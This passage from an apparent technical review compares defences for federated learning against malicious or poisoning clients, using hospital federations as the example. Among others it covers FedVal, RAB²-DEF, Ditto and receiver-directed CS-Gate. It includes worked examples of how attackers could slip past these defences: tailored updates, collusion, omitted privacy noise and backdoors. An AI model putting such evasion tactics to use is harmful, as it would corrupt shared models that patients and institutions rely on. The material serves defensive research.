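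| Clinic | Loss, common condition | Loss, rare condition | Average loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 0.4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 19% |
| D | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 42% |

FedVal gives D the most weight, whereas a rule that drops the client with the highest average loss would drop it. Valadi's team, in their experiments, also added a term for average loss, which would lower D's weight to 26%, still slightly above the others'.

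On FEMNIST, accuracy on lowercase letters, which are rare in the data, was 32% under FedAvg and 53% under FedVal. In a census income task, the share of high earners that the model recognised in under-represented groups rose from 19% to 50% when FedVal's score included those groups. FedVal also coped with an attack by 80% of clients.

About ten validation examples per class were enough for a good defence. Ten examples are easy to collect for handwritten digits, but for a rare disease they may have to come from the one clinic that treats it. If the validation set contains no such cases, the server has no basis for crediting the clinic's updates, so it again matters who chooses the root data.

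The leniency also helps a careful attacker. Suppose one of ten clients raises the loss on one of ten classes and is average on the rest. Its own loss enlarges $M_c$, so it lies five typical gaps from the average however much harm it does. With the extra term, it scores 65 and an honest client scores about 109, so it keeps 59% of an honest client's weight. The penalty grows only once that class does worse than the other classes on average. FedVal did stop almost all of a backdoor attack in which 20% of clients labelled horses as deer, so this weakness may be hard to exploit. Valadi and colleagues also warn that colluding clients could shift the averages to help one another.

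### Comparing what the models look at

*RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) tries to separate clients with skewed data from attackers by comparing explanations instead of accuracy. For each validation image, the server identifies the pixels that matter most to each client's model. If a client has few examples of zero, its model's important pixels may still follow the outline of a zero, whereas a poisoned model's important pixels are scattered.

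The server scores each client by how closely its pixel maps resemble the other clients' maps, then measures how far each score falls below the top score. It excludes any client whose gap is more than 3.03 times the average gap. If the gaps follow an exponential distribution, as the designers assume, this rule excludes about 5% of clients per round even when all are honest.

They compared the method with DDaBA, their earlier defence, which ranks clients by accuracy. Each test appears to have included five attackers and five clients with skewed data. The table shows the average number of them that each method discarded per round on CIFAR-10.

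| Attack | Skewed clients, DDaBA | Skewed clients, RAB²-DEF | Attackers, DDaBA | Attackers, RAB²-DEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | 1.03 | 0.15 | 4.92 | 4.92 |
| Random weights | 0.31 | 0 | 4.96 | 4.96 |
| Backdoor | 1.72 | 0.31 | 3.39 | 4.18 |

This is unusually direct evidence that a defence can make fewer false positives without missing more attackers. However, the server needed 2,000 validation images on CIFAR-10, far more than the 100 root examples FLTrust used. The score also compares each client with the others, so an honest site whose scanner produces a different kind of image could still stand out. An attacker might pass by keeping its model's attention on the usual pixels while changing the model's answers, and the study did not include an attack designed to do so.

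### Giving every client its own model

A low trust score does less damage if a hospital doesn't have to use the shared model as it stands. Li, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Ditto*, keep the usual shared model but also train a personal model $v_k$ for each client:

$$\min_{v_k}\ f_k(v_k) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert v_k - w^*\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_k$ is the client's own loss, and $w^*$ is the best shared model. At $\lambda = 0$, the client trains alone. As $\lambda$ grows, the personal model approaches the shared one. Each client trains both models in the same round and sends the server only its update to the shared model.

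Suppose a clinic's best value for a parameter is 10 and its loss is half the squared distance from that value. Its personal model settles at $(10 + \lambda w^*)/(1+\lambda)$, where $w^*$ is the shared value and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the personal model is pulled toward it. If the server has excluded the clinic and the shared value is 0, the clinic gets 5 at $\lambda = 1$ and 9.1 at $\lambda = 0.1$. If attackers push the shared value to 1,000, the clinic gets 505 at $\lambda = 1$ and 100 at $\lambda = 0.1$. A personal model therefore reduces the harm from a false positive well, but offers limited protection against an attack that drives the shared model far away.

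On FEMNIST without an attack, Ditto reached 83.4% accuracy, against 80.4% for the shared model and 62.8% for clients that trained alone. When 20% of clients sent greatly enlarged malicious updates, the shared model's accuracy fell to 31.4% and Ditto's fell to 61.3%, about the same as training alone.

Those results depend on clients choosing $\lambda$ sensibly. Li's team let clients pick it using their own validation data, but assumed that every client could tell whether an attack was strong, which a small hospital probably couldn't do. A small hospital also gains least from leaving the shared model, because it has few records to train on.

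### Letting each site choose whose updates to use

In receiver-directed learning, each site, rather than the server, decides what to use from the other sites' models. It tests parts of those models on its own patients' data and mixes in the parts that help. An unusual hospital can then refuse updates that suit only the majority, and no central score excludes it.

Xu and Leung (2026) published a benchmark for such methods in *Does the Trust Boundary Hold over Time?* It simulates 13 sites, of which seven are Canadian majority sites, three are Canadian minority sites and three are in the US. Each minority or US site has only 30 training patients, and one group of risk factors works in the opposite direction for its patients. The patient characteristics come from public synthetic records, and a known formula generates the outcomes, so Xu and Leung can calculate exactly whether each transfer between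 sites helps.

The main method, CS-Gate, splits every model into six parts, which makes 936 possible transfers per round. A site admits a part if the accumulated evidence shows that it helps, rejects it if the evidence shows harm, and otherwise abstains. FedFomo, an older method, weights other sites' models by how much they reduce the receiving site's validation loss.

The table shows how much each method reduced log loss, a measure of prediction error, compared with each site training alone for the same 600 rounds. In the attacked runs, five majority sites reversed and doubled their updates.

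| Method | Canadian minority, no attack | US sites, no attack | Canadian minority, attack | US sites, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 0.57 | 0.43 | −4,812 | −3,790 |
| Median | 0.57 | 0.45 | −6.1 | −2.9 |
| FLTrust | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Ditto | 0.72 | 0.49 | −3,796 | −2,931 |
| FedFomo | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| CS-Gate | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.44 |

Ditto did very well until the attack made its shared model diverge, as in the example above. FLTrust still performed well under attack, although its root data came only from majority sites. FedFomo and CS-Gate were the only methods that left every honest group better off on average under attack. But even without attackers, 14% of the honest sites using CS-Gate did slightly worse than if they had trained alone.

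The long runs showed that it is hard to define when an update "helps". A site can compare an update with a fixed copy of its early model or with its current model. Suppose a site's best value is 1, it starts at 0, and it moves halfway towards another site's value of 2.5 in each round. The first step, to 1.25, lowers its loss by 0.47. The next, to 1.875, raises it by 0.35. Measured against the fixed copy, each update still shows a gain of 0.47, so the site keeps admitting updates that now do harm.

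The current model has the opposite weakness. If the other site's value is exactly 1, the measured gain shrinks to a quarter of its previous value each round, because the site has already absorbed most of the benefit. The site may then stop recognising the other as a useful partner.

After 600 rounds of the simulation, sites with a fixed reference admitted 29% of the transfers that harmed their current models, while sites that used the current model as the reference admitted 2%. But the sites with a fixed reference found 77% of the transfers that were useful to the early model, while the others found 36%. When Xu and Leung used small language models as the sites' models, sites that used the current model as the reference were admitting 43% of harmful transfers by round 100.

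Receiver-directed learning lets an attacker tailor an update to one site, so that it helps on the patients the site tests but does harm that those patients don't reveal. A site with few patients can check for less of this harm. Xu and Leung tested only reversed updates and don't claim protection against other attacks.

### Safeguards around the score

Xu and Leung also tested an audit that runs after training and does not use the admission decisions. Each site compares its federated model with its local one on patients that neither training nor admission used. It deploys the federated model only if the lower end of a confidence interval shows a gain; otherwise it keeps the local model. With 5,000 audit observations per model, sites deployed 65% to 72% of the federated models and kept 98% of the average gain. None of the deployed models did worse than the local model on the audit's own measure.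 With the fixed reference, the number of honest sites left worse off on separate test patients fell from 37 to 12 out of 260.

The audit needs a lot of data. For 13 sites, the simpler of Xu and Leung's two formulas gives a margin of error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{m}\ln\frac{26}{0.05}}$$

with $m$ observations, on a scale where the benefit runs from −1 to 1. The margin is 0.05 at 5,000 observations, 0.16 at 500 and 0.65 at 30. The simulation could generate outcomes freely, but a hospital with 30 patients can't. An attacker gains little from the audit itself, though a backdoor would survive if no audit patient triggered it.

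Other safeguards have less evidence behind them.

| Safeguard | Evidence so far | What a dishonest client gains |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum weight for every member | FedVal's baseline score is similar, but its separate effect is unmeasured | A guaranteed share of each combined update |
| Trial period for newcomers | *OpenCLAW-Nexus* has one, but its separate effect is apparently unmeasured | Full trust after behaving well for a known time |
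| Telling a site its score | FedARCH sends notices and RAB²-DEF produces pixel maps, but neither team tested whether sites benefit | Feedback for improving an attack |
| Human review before exclusion | Proposal only | Extra rounds before the server acts |
| Checks a site runs on its own data | Proposal only | A chance to report a false result |

A minimum weight, like soft weighting, is safe only with a cap on update length. With a cap of 1, a malicious hospital held at a 5% minimum weight can move the model by at most 0.05 per round, or 5 over 100 rounds if it always pushes in the same direction. A federation has to decide whether to accept that much influence from an attacker so that no member's weight ever falls to zero.

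A short trial period probably gives too little evidence to judge a site. In Xu and Leung's benchmark, one method judged each transfer on a single round of evidence and admitted none, so its sites gained nothing from the federation. A longer trial gives better evidence about faults, but an attacker can behave well until it ends. A permanent ban is worse for an honest site, and Karimireddy's team call it a high-risk decision. They add that clearing the list of suspects at regular intervals makes the result sensitive to the interval's length.

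Human review seems best suited to small federations. In the earlier example with five attackers among 100 clients, a reviewer would face 14 flags per round, most of them wrong. In a federation of six hospitals, a coordinator can call a flagged hospital and ask whether it changed its scanner or treats different patients, which the updates alone can't show. The hospital could keep a small, capped weight during the review, so that an attacker could do less damage in the extra time.

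The hospital could also run an agreed program on its own records to look for inverted images, missing labels or impossible values, and report only the result. This would catch accidental faults, but a malicious hospital can fake the report, so a clean result alone should not restore trust.

### When the server is not allowed to see the updates

Most of these remedies assume that the server can read individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. The server then can't flag any individual hospital, whether honest or malicious, so FedVal, RAB²-DEF and nearest-neighbour mixing don't work in their usual form. Receiver-directed learning needs even more openness, because the sites examine one another's models.

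Ditto still works with secure aggregation because clients send the server only what ordinary federated learning requires. Karimireddy et al. say that centred clipping can also work with secure aggregation when it uses a single step. Each client can limit how far its update is from the previous combined update, so the server needs only the sum of the updates. The server must be able to check that clients obey the limit, or an attacker can ignore it.

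Bucketing could balance privacy against robustness to attackers if the server used secure aggregation within each group and saw only the group averages. Larger groups would hide each client's update better but give attackers more influence. If two of 20 clients are attackers, groups of two leave at least eight of the ten groups free of attackers, while groups of five may leave only two of four.

Some federations add random noise to the updates so that nobody can reconstruct patients' records from them. Valadi and colleagues expect this noise to make outlier-based defences more likely to flag honest clients, because it makes honest updates differ more from one another. In their FEMNIST test, which used noise and capped updates and had 10% malicious clients, MultiKrum did worse than plain averaging. They attribute this mainly to attackers that scaled their updates to look normal while MultiKrum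 discarded half of all clients.

Noise also distorts scores based on direction. Suppose an update has length 1 and a million parameters, and the client adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 to each parameter. The noise has a length of about 3, so the update's cosine with a clean reference falls to about 32% of its original value. An honest client's score would drop from 0.40 to 0.13, and a server with a fixed cutoff of 0.2 would reject it. If clients add the noise themselves, an attacker can leave it out. An attacker with a cosine of 0.20 and no noise would then get about 1.6 times the honest client's weight under FLTrust.
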